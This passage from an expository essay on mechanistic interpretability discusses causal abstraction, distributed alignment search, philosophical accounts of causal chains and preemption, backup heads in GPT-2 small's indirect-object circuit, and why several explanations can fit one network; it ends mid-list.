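Each neuron mixes both inputs, so patching one neuron alters information about both. But 0.94n1 − 0.34n2 gives x1, and 0.34n1 + 0.94n2 gives x2. An experimenter can rewrite the activations in terms of these two combinations, which rotates the axes by 20 degrees, then patch one combination and convert back.

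In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search finds one by training: it keeps the network's parameters fixed and adjusts the rotation so that the patched network's answers match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. Because the training maximizes the same agreement that the researcher will later report as evidence, she should measure that agreement on pairs of inputs that the search has not used.

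### A tree inside a network

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues work through the hierarchical equality task in full. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is True if the shapes match within both pairs or within neither. For example, the answer is True if one pair is two pentagons and the other is two triangles, or if one is a pentagon and a square and the other is a triangle and a square. It is False if one pair is two pentagons and the other is a triangle and a square. Psychologists have used tasks like this to test whether infants and other animals can reason about relations between relations.

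The algorithm has seven variables. X1 to X4 are the shapes, Y1 is True if X1 and X2 match, Y2 is True if X3 and X4 match, and Z, the answer, is True if Y1 and Y2 have the same value.

The network has eight input neurons, two for each shape, followed by two hidden layers and two output neurons, one for True and one for False. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues set its weights by hand. The first hidden layer measures how much the shapes in each pair differ. If we call the difference p for the first pair and q for the second, the rest of the network computes

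|p − q| − (1 − ε)(p + q),

where ε is a small positive number. Take ε = 0.01 and suppose, for simplicity, that two different shapes always differ by 1. The result is 0 if both pairs match, −1.98 if neither does, and 0.01 if only one does. Its sign therefore settles the answer.

The alignment map pairs each shape with its two input neurons, Y1 with the first four neurons of the first hidden layer, Y2 with the other four, and Z with the output neurons. No variable corresponds to the second hidden layer, so the algorithm can match the network without describing every layer.

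There are 81 possible inputs, which gives 6,561 (81²) combinations of a base and a single source, and 531,441 (81³) combinations of a base and separate sources for Y1 and Y2. The article's accompanying code confirms that the network matches the algorithm in every case. In one of these tests, the base is two pentagons followed by a triangle and a square, and the source is a square and a pentagon followed by two triangles. Both have the answer False, because exactly one pair matches in each. But if the experimenter replaces the base's Y2 with the source's, the answer becomes True, because the first pair matches in the base and the second pair matches in the source. This answer can't have been copied from the source, whose own answer was False.

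The graph of this algorithm is a tree, not a chain. It contains chains, such as X1 → Y1 → Z, but none of them is enough to predict what the network will do. Suppose the first pair is two pentagons, and someone changes X1 to a square. Y1 goes from True to False. Z then goes from True to False if the second pair matches, but from False to True if it doesn't, so someone who knew only this chain couldn't say in which direction the answer would change.

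Atticus Geiger and other colleagues found no groups of neurons in a trained network that matched the variables of the tree. The tree did match when they allowed a rotation of a hidden layer, although nobody could have seen the match by looking at the weights.

### When the match is only partial

Larger models usually match an algorithm only in part. Geiger, Lu and colleagues studied BERT, a language model from Google, after training it to judge how two sentences are logically related. It got 88 per cent of a hard test right, and patching showed that it partly followed a tree-shaped algorithm for this task. They found no sign of that algorithm in a simpler network, which got only 46 per cent right.

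Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give a general way to score partial matches. A researcher chooses a measure of how similar two states are, a probability for each intervention, and a way to summarise the results. IIA is one such score, based on whether outputs are equal and averaged over interventions. Someone worried about safety might prefer the worst case, because the average could be 99 per cent even if the match failed completely on a rare but dangerous kind of input.

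The same score can also mean different things in different tasks. Suppose an experimenter patches a location that has no effect on the answer. In the adding task, the network will still agree with the algorithm that computes S on about 7 per cent of input pairs, those where a + b happens to be the same in both inputs. In the shapes task, patching such a location and calling it Y2 would give agreement on 56 per cent of input pairs, because the algorithm's answer changes only when the second pair matches in one input and not in the other. An IIA of 60 per cent would therefore be good evidence in the adding task but almost worthless in the shapes task.

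Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tested the claim that a model adds the first two numbers first. They trained GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer language model, until it solved every sum of three numbers from 1 to 10, and searched each layer for the variables of several algorithms. Up to layer 4, they could find each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, they could find only the complete sum. In the layers between, every partial sum had a middling score. The sum of the first two numbers scored higher than the other pairs, probably because GPT-2 has access to the first number when it processes the second, but not to the third. The claim therefore describes the model better than the other simple descriptions do, but it is only partly true.

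Pîslar and colleagues note that an algorithm that scores 70 per cent could be mostly right or completely misleading. A higher score is not always better, because an algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the complete sum matches the model perfectly at every layer but doesn't explain how the model adds. They therefore also report strength, the share of inputs for which the researcher commits to an algorithm with some intermediate step before the complete sum. A researcher can raise the score by accepting lower strength, or the reverse.

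They also let different algorithms cover different inputs. On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, no single algorithm matched the model perfectly on more than about half of them, but two combinations did so on 75 and 88 per cent. This fits their idea that the layer at which the model moves from one stage of a calculation to the next varies with the input. But their procedure assigns inputs to algorithms according to which patches worked, so part of the improvement comes from the selection. It also lists the inputs without explaining why the model would treat them differently. A rule for when the model switches, such as "when the first number is small", would be more convincing if it passed a fresh test.

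An algorithm that fits a network less closely can sometimes explain it better. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, imagine a network that follows the tree for hierarchical equality almost perfectly but treats one particular unequal pair as equal. An algorithm with this exception built in would match the network exactly. But the plain tree lets us explain the network's wrong answer as the result of misclassifying that pair. If the exception is part of the algorithm, treating the pair as equal is not a mistake, so we lose that explanation.

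### The small graphs behind common experiments

Researchers who patch a component or search for a circuit often don't write down an algorithm. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that such experiments still test very small causal graphs.

In mediation analysis, the graph is the chain X → Z → Y, where X is the input, Z is a hidden vector and Y is the output. Z mediates the whole effect of X on Y if the indirect effect through Z equals the total effect for every change of input. This condition holds exactly when the chain is a causal abstraction of the network without an extra arrow from X to Y.

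In circuit discovery, researchers look for a small part of the network that can carry out a task when they ablate everything else. The graph is X → Y ← K, where K is a switch. When K is 0, the whole network runs. When K is 1, the experimenter cuts the connections outside the circuit, and the behaviour should stay the same. A circuit that passes this test is sufficient for the behaviour. But no variable in the graph represents any intermediate value the circuit computes, so the test can't distinguish a circuit that adds the first two numbers first from one that adds the last two first.

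Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed a more demanding test, causal scrubbing, in 2022. The experimenter starts with a proposed algorithm and replaces values throughout the network with values from other inputs. Where the algorithm has a variable, she uses only inputs that give that variable the same value, and everywhere else she uses random inputs. If the algorithm is right, the model should perform as well as before. For example, S = a + b is 3 on both (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 9), so copying the value at S's supposed location from the second run into the first should leave the first answer at 6. If that location held b + c instead, the answer would become 1 + 10 = 11, and the hypothesis would fail.

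Chan's method, causal scrubbing, can expose a wrong algorithm. But unlike the patch that turned 6 into 12, it doesn't test whether giving S a different value changes the answer as the algorithm predicts. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore represent it by the graph with a switch, as they do circuit discovery.

The three-variable chain is suitable for asking whether a component carries an effect, but it is too small to show how a model adds. "Task-specific causal graph" is therefore a better standard than "causal chain", the other phrase Mueller and colleagues use.

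### What it takes to compute something

Why should a match between interventions show that a network runs an algorithm? Philosophers have asked this about computers and brains for decades. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if an object implements a program whenever we can label the states it passes through with the program's states, then almost anything, even a rock, implements almost any program. David Chalmers replied that an object implements a program only if it has separate parts whose causal relations mirror those in the program.

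Geiger, Harding and Icard use causal abstraction to say exactly what "mirror" means. Like Woodward, they think that we explain a behaviour by finding what makes a difference to it. A computational explanation does this with a computational model, and they think that any such model can be read causally. In a Turing machine, for instance, which reads and writes symbols on a tape, the variables are the cells of the tape, and holding a cell fixed is an intervention. If a model is a causal abstraction of a network, then whatever it implies about interventions also holds of the network. On this view of explanation, this is enough for the network to count as implementing the model. They acknowledge that some philosophers, including Gualtiero Piccinini, deny that computational explanation is causal.

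They also allow a researcher to redescribe the network's variables, for example by a rotation, before she compares the network with the algorithm, which can have odd consequences. Suppose another circuit for hierarchical equality has two variables. D1 records whether the first pair matches, and D2 computes the final answer directly from all four shapes. The output copies D2, and the circuit never uses D1. We can still recover every variable of the tree from this circuit, because the second pair matches exactly when D1 and D2 agree. But to change "whether the first pair matches" in the way the tree requires, an experimenter would have to overwrite D1 and also replace the rule for D2.

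Geiger, Harding and Icard say that this circuit runs the tree algorithm in a minimal sense, but that the tree is a poor explanation of it. Most people would say that the circuit doesn't run the algorithm at all. A good explanation also helps us predict what a system will do in new cases. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by following the tree, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should be able to solve it with arrows as well. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention evidence that in language models, variables that researchers had located by patching helped to predict behaviour on new versions of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars. A variable that exists only under a contrived redescription is unlikely to help with such predictions.

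This position is reasonable, but it makes "the network implements this algorithm" a weak claim until the researcher says which redescriptions she allowed. If she allows all of them, the network counts as implementing nearly every algorithm, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves under mild assumptions.

### Loops, lists and longer inputs

A different worry is that an algorithm is more than a causal graph. Textbook algorithms use data structures such as lists, loop for as long as necessary, and work on inputs of any length. A causal graph for adding three numbers doesn't specify what happens when there are four.

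Even in simple addition, the same causal graph can fit more than one algorithm. A model that adds the first two of three numbers first might be keeping a running total, which for four numbers would be ((a + b) + c) + d, or adding in pairs, which would be (a + b) + (c + d). For three numbers, both methods can reduce to the same graph, with S = a + b and O = S + c. They differ on (1, 2, 3, 4), where the running total has intermediate sums of 3 and 6, while adding in pairs gives 3 and 7. Experiments with only three numbers therefore can't show which method the model has learned.

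Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues answer the general worry with the example of bubble sort, a method for putting a list in order. It goes through the list from left to right, swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order, and repeats this until a pass changes nothing. Given (3, 1, 2), it swaps 3 with 1 and then 3 with 2 to get (1, 2, 3). The next pass changes nothing, so it stops.

The causal model of this algorithm has a row of variables for the list at the start of each pass, plus variables for the result of each comparison and for the number being carried along. The rows and columns are infinite, so the model can handle a list of any length, and variables that a short list doesn't need hold a blank. The loop becomes a pattern that repeats from row to row. Because the same functions apply in every row, a few equations describe the whole graph.

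They then simplify this model in stages. First they remove the comparisons, but each row still shows the result of a complete pass. Next they merge the rows, so that each variable holds the whole history of one position in the list. The arrows now form loops because these histories depend on each other. Finally, they keep only the value each history settles on, and the model just turns unsorted lists into sorted ones. This description is accurate, but it is equally true of every other sorting method.

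A task-specific causal graph answers the objection that causal models can't represent loops and lists, but the arrows alone don't identify an algorithm. An algorithm that returns item k of a list has the same arrows as one that adds k and all the items, because in both the output can depend on k and on every item. Mueller and colleagues can defend their claim that an algorithm is a causal graph only if the graph includes its functions and the task specifies a range of inputs.

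The infinite graph doesn't remove the practical limits of a trained model. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps in a single pass. It could complete a few rounds of a loop, but not as many as an arbitrarily long list might need. Each layer also has its own parameters, so a model might learn to carry out the first round in layer 3 and separately learn to carry out the second in layer 5. Patching could then confirm bubble sort on lists of four numbers even if the model fails on lists of eight. A researcher who says that a model uses bubble sort should report how long the lists were and whether she tested longer ones.

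## Does causal influence pass along a chain inside a model?

David Lewis's theory of causation is a closer source for the survey's definition of a mechanism than anything in Salmon or Pearl. In *Causation* (1973), Lewis starts from dependence between events: if c and e both occurred, e depends causally on c when e would not have occurred without c. A causal chain is a sequence of actual events, each of which depends causally on the one before, and c is a cause of e if and only if a causal chain leads from c to e. Mueller and colleagues date the chain to a 1986 work, but the 1973 article already contains the full definition.

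Lewis was defining causation, though, not mechanism. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2008) attribute the chain account of causation to Lewis and reject it.

One of their reasons is that causation isn't always transitive. If it were, then whenever c causes d and d causes e, c would also cause e. When interpretability researchers test a chain one link at a time and then draw a conclusion about the whole chain, they are relying on transitivity.

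### Why Lewis needed chains

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates the problem with two assassins, A and B, who aim at a dictator. A fires and kills him. B sees A pull the trigger and holds back, but would have fired if A had not. The death doesn't depend on A's taking aim, because without it B would have killed the dictator. Philosophers call it preemption when one cause produces an effect and keeps a backup cause from producing it.

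Lewis's solution was to look at an event in between, such as the flight of A's bullet. The bullet's flight depends on A's taking aim. The death depends on the bullet's flight, because B has given up by the time the bullet is in mid-air, so if it had vanished then, nobody would have killed the dictator. A chain of two links therefore leads from A to the death, and no such chain leads from B.

This works only if we hold the past fixed when we imagine removing the bullet. Otherwise we could conclude that without the bullet, A can't have fired, so B would have fired instead. Patching a network holds the past fixed automatically, because overwriting a value in layer 8 leaves the values in layers 1 to 7 unchanged.

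### Links that don't add up

Lewis made causation transitive by definition, and his critics looked for chains in which each event causes the next but the first does not cause the last. In an example from Douglas Ehring, Jones throws potassium salts into a fire, which turns the flame purple, and the purple flame ignites something nearby. It seems wrong to say that the salts caused the ignition, since an ordinary yellow flame would have done the same.

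We can write this with three variables. Let x be 1 if Jones adds the salts, let z be 0 for no flame, 1 for a yellow flame and 2 for a purple one, and let y be 1 if the material ignites:

z = 1 + x
y = 1 if z is at least 1, and 0 otherwise.

With the salts, z is 2 and y is 1. Without them, z would have been 1, so z depends on x. If someone had put the fire out, z and y would both have been 0, so y depends on z. But y doesn't depend on x, because x can only change z between 1 and 2, and y is 1 either way.

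A researcher could easily make this mistake with a network. She tests the first link by comparing two inputs and sees z change. She tests the second by ablating z to zero and sees y change. Both tests succeed, although the difference between her two inputs never reaches the output. If she had patched z from one input into the other in the second test, y would have stayed the same and she would have noticed the mistake.

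Some defenders of transitivity make a similar point about the fire. Cei Maslen argues that causal claims involve contrasts. The salts made the flame purple rather than yellow, while the flame's presence, rather than its absence, ignited the material. The contrasts don't match, so the two claims don't form a chain. L. A. Paul distinguishes the flame's colour from its touching the material. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) gives up transitivity instead, and points out that on Halpern and Pearl's definition, a cause of a specific result need not cause a vaguer result that follows from it. By this reasoning, the salts caused the flame to be purple but did not cause it to be purple or yellow, and ignition needed only a flame that was purple or yellow.

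These replies don't help with a case from Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder, and his survival depended on the ducking, but he would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. With x for the boulder, d for the ducking and y for survival,

d = x
y = 1 − ReLU(x − d),

and y is 1 whatever x is. Lewis accepted the odd conclusion. He said that boulders generally kill people, but that this one caused the hiker to duck and so was a cause of his survival. That is consistent, but it makes "cause" a poor guide to what a component contributes. A component that sets off both a threat and its remedy would count as a cause of an output that is the same with or without it.

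### Chains in a transformer

Aaron Mueller, the survey's first author, has himself argued that dependence often fails to pass along chains in a network. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, recommends the chain definition of a mechanism in a footnote and then spends much of the paper on what goes wrong with chains. He takes from Joseph Halpern two conditions that together guarantee that dependence carries over from A through B to C:

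- for every value B can take, some value of A produces it;
- every path from A to C goes through B.

The purple flame example violates the first condition because the salts can't produce the value 0. The boulder example violates the second because the boulder threatens the hiker directly as well as making him duck.

Mueller thinks that neither condition is likely to hold between small parts of a network. The case against the second is strong, because many paths can connect the same two parts. In a model with twelve attention heads per layer, if two heads have three layers between them, 1,728 paths connect them through one head in each of those layers, and many others skip layers. Only a bottleneck such as the complete residual stream lies on every path, and such a bottleneck is too coarse to explain much.

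His case against the first condition is that many neurons act on B at once, so no value of A alone fixes B. This seems hasty, because the other neurons have definite values on a given input, so setting A does fix B. More often, the problem is that A changes B only a little, as with the salts. If the two conditions fail, A is no longer guaranteed to affect C, but it still may, so the researcher has to measure whether it does.

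These puzzles concern events that either happen or don't, while influence in a network comes in degrees. Mueller argues that strong links can still add up to a weak chain. If b = a and y = b − 0.9a, raising a by 1 raises b by 1, and raising b by 1 with a held fixed raises y by 1, but raising a by 1 raises y by only 0.1. Researchers who build circuits usually drop any component whose effect on the output falls below some threshold, so they would probably drop a.

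This can remove the part of a circuit that explains how the rest arises. Samuel Marks and colleagues had traced how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues a numbered list from 3 to 4. Their circuit included a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but no arrows led into it. Mueller ran their method again, measuring effects on this feature instead of on the next token. He found a chain from features for particular numbers in layer 0, to sequences of numbers in layer 1, to increasing sequences in layer 2. A parallel chain started from commas. He also found features for numbers inside citations, which may have reflected only the texts he used.

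Keeping only the components that affect the output misses the steps that build an important feature, but keeping every local effect makes the graph too large to understand. Mueller recommends keeping some local effects and treating each arrow as a claim about only the two components it connects. This advice is sensible, but it means that a chain of tested links is weaker evidence than it looks, because arrows from A to B and from B to C imply nothing about whether A affects C until someone tests that pair.

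### A head with a backup

Two attention heads are enough to reproduce the case of the assassins. Let the main head output a, which is normally 1. A later backup head takes a as its input, and the result is the sum of the two outputs:

b = 1 − a
y = a + b.

Normally b is 0 and y is 1. If an experimenter ablates the main head, b rises to 1 and y stays at 1. If she ablates the backup, nothing changes, because b is already 0. Testing one head at a time, she would conclude that neither matters, although the main head supplied the whole output.

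Lewis's bullet suggests a better test. The main head's contribution to the final sum gets its own variable, d = a, so that y = d + b, and the backup still receives a. If a researcher sets d to 0, a is still 1, so the backup outputs 0 and y falls to 0. Thus y depends on d and d depends on a, which makes a chain from a to y. In a transformer, the researcher sets d to 0 by removing the main head's output from what the model's last step receives while leaving it in what later heads receive.

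The fall of 1 in this test is the main head's direct effect. Ordinary ablation gave a fall of 0, which is the head's total effect. The difference is the amount by which the rest of the network made up for the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair.

Lewis's later theory also counts the main head as a cause, for the same reason. In 2000 he replaced dependence with influence, where changing when or how the cause occurs changes when or how the effect occurs, but he still defined causation by a chain. If a falls slightly, to 0.9, b rises to 0.1 and y is still 1, so a has no overall influence on y. But a influences d, and d influences y, because lowering d to 0.9 while a stays at 1 lowers y to 0.9. When self-repair is perfect, then, neither small nor large changes to the main head reveal its influence unless an experimenter tests the links separately.

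### The circuit for "Mary"

Researchers first found backup heads in GPT-2 small, which has twelve attention heads in each of its twelve layers. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple algorithm can find it by listing the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains.

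They measured success by the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John" before it turns scores into probabilities. The average was 3.56, and the model preferred the right name in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 sentences. They traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven classes:

- duplicate token heads work at the second "John" and signal that the name has occurred before, and where;
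- previous token heads and induction heads work as a pair and supply the same signal by a longer route;
- S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, "John") bring this signal to the end of the sentence and turn the next heads' attention away from "John";
- name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output;
- negative name mover heads write against the names they attend to, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident;
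- backup name mover heads take over when the name movers are missing.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a technique they called path patching. They changed a head's output only along chosen paths, let the later parts of the model respond, and measured the change in the logit difference. To find the S-inhibition heads, they patched the path from each earlier head to the name movers and checked whether the logit difference favoring "Mary" shrank. This tested whether influence on the name movers carried through to the output.

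The duplicate token and induction heads mainly pass on where "John" first occurred, not the name. Patching them with values from sentences in which the position information was different reduced the logit difference by at least 88 per cent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. When the repeated name was changed but left in the same position, the reduction was less than 8 per cent as large.

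This is good evidence that influence passes along several steps inside a model. Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model relies on repetition to rule out "John", repeating "Mary" should make it more likely to choose "John". In passages with an extra sentence about Mary, the model preferred "John" 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent on the original sentences and 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence was about John. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of such examples without the circuit.

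The structure is still not one chain, because the signal that "John" is a repetition arrives by two routes, and "Mary" reaches the name movers separately, from its own position in the sentence. Tracing only the signal about "John" would show which name the model avoids but not where it gets "Mary".

### What the backup heads did to the scores

To check that they had missed nothing, Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. They repeated their path patching on the ablated model, found other heads now writing "Mary" to the output, and labelled the eight strongest as backups.

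These heads are messier than the one in the equations above, because not all of them were inactive before the ablation. Four already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and the other two mostly followed John. Wang and colleagues guessed that the redundancy came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any single part, but they did not test this. Mueller also counts as preemption the "Hydra effects" that McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023, so GPT-2 small is not the only case.

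Redundancy makes circuit scores hard to interpret. To measure faithfulness, Wang and colleagues ablated every attention head outside the circuit, and the circuit kept 87 per cent of the logit difference. But they left the MLPs running, and the model could not do the task at all without the MLPs after the first layer, so the circuit's 26 heads were not sufficient by themselves. A smaller circuit without the backup heads or the negative heads scored about as well, so the score did not show whether those heads belonged in the circuit.

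Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of a model that runs two identical circuits side by side and gives the right answer if either succeeds. Either circuit alone is perfectly faithful but is only half of what the model does. They therefore propose testing a circuit for completeness by removing the same heads from it and from the full model, then checking whether the two still perform alike. If the proposed circuit is only one of the two, it can no longer produce the answer once its heads are removed, while the full model still works through the other one.

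A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible subsets to remove, so the test used a sample. When random subsets or whole classes of heads were removed, the circuit and the full model performed similarly. But a search for the worst subsets, adding one head at a time, found some that left a gap of 3.09 between the two, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. The smaller circuit did about as badly. By the strictest test, the circuit was still missing something, and the subsets that showed this mixed several classes of heads in ways that were hard to interpret.

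Whether a head's influence reaches the output also depends on which property of the output a researcher measures. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task and model but reports an accuracy of only 79.7 per cent. This is probably a different measure from the 99.3 per cent, since a model can prefer "Mary" to "John" and still rank some other word above both. A head that raised the scores of both names by 2 could change how often the model outputs either name without changing the logit difference.

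### When two causes are both enough

In overdetermination, two causes act together and each would have been enough, whereas in preemption the backup acts only if the first cause doesn't. Suppose that two neurons have activations a1 and a2, both equal to 1, and that y = min(1, a1 + a2). Removing either neuron leaves y at 1, and only removing both brings it to 0. Lewis set such cases aside because "I lack firm naive opinions about them". An interpretability researcher can't ignore them, because a search that ablates one component at a time would miss both neurons.

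Mueller argues that such a search systematically misses causes. He imagines one neuron that detects words about geography and another that detects words about politics, both of which help the model predict the name of a country. On texts about both subjects, either neuron may be enough for the prediction, so ablating only one seems to make no difference. On a text about rivers, only the geography neuron is active, and ablating it has a visible effect. Researchers who test many kinds of text are therefore less likely to overlook such neurons than those who use a single template, such as the sentences about Mary and John.

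It is less clear how often this happens. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Effects in a network usually add up, and if y is a1 + a2 and the two activations are equal, removing either neuron halves y. Wang and colleagues also thought training was unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, though parts may look redundant on a narrow set of inputs. Mueller's argument is therefore stronger for preemption, since the backup heads are a real example of it.

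He recommends that researchers switch components on as well as off. If a1 and a2 both start at 0, raising either one raises y from 0 to 1, so the experimenter finds both. But switching components on can't replace ablation. In a system where y = min(a1, a2), y is above 0 only when both neurons are active. Switching on one of them from zero does nothing, while removing one when both are active brings y down to 0. The experimenter needs both kinds of test to find the causes in both systems.

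Ablating components together also works in principle, but GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which keeps the component with the largest effect and then looks for the next. This works for a backup head whose effect can be detected once the main head is ablated. It helps less with y = min(1, a1 + a2), because neither neuron has any effect at the first step, which gives no basis for choosing between them.

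### Freezing the backup

Computer scientists have tried to find a definition of cause that covers all of these cases. They call the subject actual causation because it concerns what caused a particular event, not what tends to cause what. Their standard example also comes from Hall. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's passes through the empty space a moment later. Lewis's chain fails here because Billy's rock could still shatter the bottle until Suzy's does, so the shattering does not depend on Suzy's rock at any earlier point.

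Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the simplest version of the definition. Setting some variables X to values x is an actual cause of an outcome if

- X has the values x, and the outcome occurs;
- we can hold some other variables at their actual values and change X so that the outcome no longer occurs;
- no smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

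Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle does not shatter, so her throw was a cause. If we hold fixed that Suzy's rock hit and take away Billy's throw, the bottle still shatters, and no other choice of facts to hold fixed makes his throw a cause.

The same procedure finds the main head in the earlier example. If an experimenter freezes the backup at 0 and ablates the main head, y falls from 1 to 0. Freezing the backup differs from ablating it if it was already partly active. Suppose the main head outputs 1, and the backup outputs 0.3 normally and 1 when the main head is ablated. Normally y is 1.3. Ablating the main head alone lowers y to 1, ablating it with the backup frozen at 0.3 lowers y to 0.3, and ablating both lowers y to 0. Only the second experiment measures the main head's own contribution of 1.

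Overdetermination shows why the definition has changed over the years. Suppose two arsonists each drop a match, and either match would have burned down the forest. Halpern and Pearl's definition lets us imagine that the second match was never lit, which makes the first match a cause on its own. They had to add a condition so that this freedom didn't make Billy's throw a cause as well. Halpern's version lets us hold other variables fixed only at their actual values, so neither match is a cause by itself. The two matches together are a cause, and Halpern calls each one part of a cause. Similarly, ablating two redundant neurons together identifies the pair as a cause and each neuron as part of it.

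The definition has uses outside philosophy. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) includes a case in which changing a person's gender did not change the outcome, because it also changed the result of an intermediate check. Holding that check at its actual result showed that gender was a cause.

Halpern says that the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful, and he doesn't claim to have proved his own right. Dyrkolbotn (2017) objects in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* that the two main theories in this tradition let us treat a possible cause as preempted without independent evidence that it was. Experimenters on networks can get that evidence by ablating the main head and checking whether the backup's output rises.

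A more serious difficulty for interpretability is that the answer depends on how finely someone draws the graph. In the equations for the hiker, the boulder did not cause his survival, since y is 1 whatever x is. Now add a variable k for whether the boulder reaches the place where he stands:

k = x
d = x
y = 1 − ReLU(k − d).

If we freeze k at its actual value, 1, and set x to 0, the hiker doesn't duck, the boulder arrives anyway, and he dies. So in the finer graph, the boulder's rolling counts as a cause of his survival. Halpern and Pearl accept that two closely related models can differ on what counts as a cause, and think people should argue about which model is better. In a transformer, a researcher can split almost any arrow by adding the state of the residual stream at another layer to the graph as a variable, so she can change what counts as a cause without changing the network.

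Actual causation also concerns one run at a time, whereas a mechanism is supposed to explain a behaviour in general. To the extent that the backup heads are inactive when GPT-2 small writes "Mary", they are not among the causes of that word, and a causal chain from input to output would omit them. Wang and colleagues still included them among the 26 heads, which seems right because the model is organised so that these heads respond when the name movers fail. If an engineer tried to stop the model from preferring "Mary" to "John" by deleting only the name movers, the preference would remain almost as strong as before.

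## Does causal testing single out one mechanism?

Suppose that y = pqx, where p and q are unknown constants. Measurements of x and y can determine the product pq but not p or q individually. If the data fit y = 6x perfectly, p and q could be 2 and 3, 1 and 6, or any other pair whose product is 6, and more data would not narrow the choice. Statisticians say that pq is identifiable but that p and q individually are not.

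*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to neural networks. Researchers first fix the behaviour they want to explain and the standard an explanation has to meet. The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate meets that standard. A precise definition doesn't guarantee a single candidate. "Two numbers whose product is 6" is precise, but many pairs fit it, and many causal graphs may likewise fit a precise definition of a mechanism.

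Two explanations of the same behaviour don't always conflict, since one may describe it in more detail than the other. Méloux and colleagues call explanations incompatible only if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for a computer to try every possible circuit in it. They tested two common strategies. One is to find a circuit and then work out what it computes, and the other is to start with an algorithm and look for a place in the network that matches it.

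For the circuit strategy, they ran every circuit without the rest of the network and kept the 85 that made no mistakes. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. A reading was valid if the neuron's activations could be divided into 0s and 1s that fitted the gate. Each circuit had 535.8 valid readings on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

A single neuron shows how this can happen. Let n = 1.2a + b, where the inputs a and b are each 0 or 1. Then n is 0 if both inputs are 0, 1 if only b is 1, 1.2 if only a is 1, and 2.2 if both are 1. If we read values above 0.5 as 1 and the rest as 0, the neuron computes OR. With a threshold of 2 it computes AND, and with a threshold of 1.1 it copies a. The readings of later neurons have to be consistent with those of earlier ones, but many combinations of readings are.

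For the algorithm strategy, Méloux and colleagues took just two algorithms for XOR and tried every group of neurons as a location for their variables. They found 159 placements with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 per cent, including some for each algorithm. In the earlier adding task, one patch was enough to separate two algorithms because it would give 12 under one and 13 under the other. But that experiment tested both algorithms at the same location, whereas here each algorithm could have its own neurons and its own rule for reading them.

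The first total probably exaggerates the disagreement. Circuits did not have to be as small as possible, so adding a harmless neuron to a perfect circuit would produce another one to count. The three readings of n describe the same four numbers and conflict only because a logic gate allows only two values. The 159 placements are harder to dismiss because they include different algorithms that passed a test with interventions.

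The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm strategy as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. The circuit figures are lower bounds because the search skipped any circuit that kept 70 per cent or more of the network. No network had exactly one explanation under the circuit strategy, and fewer than 2 per cent did under the algorithm strategy.

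By contrast, the number of explanations fell when networks had more to compute. Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute up to six logic gates at once, expecting this to leave them less spare capacity. The decrease was significant up to four gates, but any change beyond that was too small to be significant. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which perform many tasks, but the results give no reason to think the number would fall to one.

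Méloux and colleagues also tested a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. They could not search all of it, so they searched its last few layers, which had three neurons each, and found 3,209 valid circuits there. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, each of the 3,209 can complete it, so the whole network has at least that many. This is still weak evidence about transformers, because the part they searched was tiny. They reply that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should show why.

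### A map that does the computing itself

Méloux and colleagues looked for each variable in a group of neurons. Distributed alignment search also allows rotations, and the definition of causal abstraction allows far more complicated alignment maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter and colleagues prove that if researchers put no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, as long as

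- the possible inputs could in principle be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts can;
- no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer;
- at every layer, there are activations that would lead the network to each possible answer;
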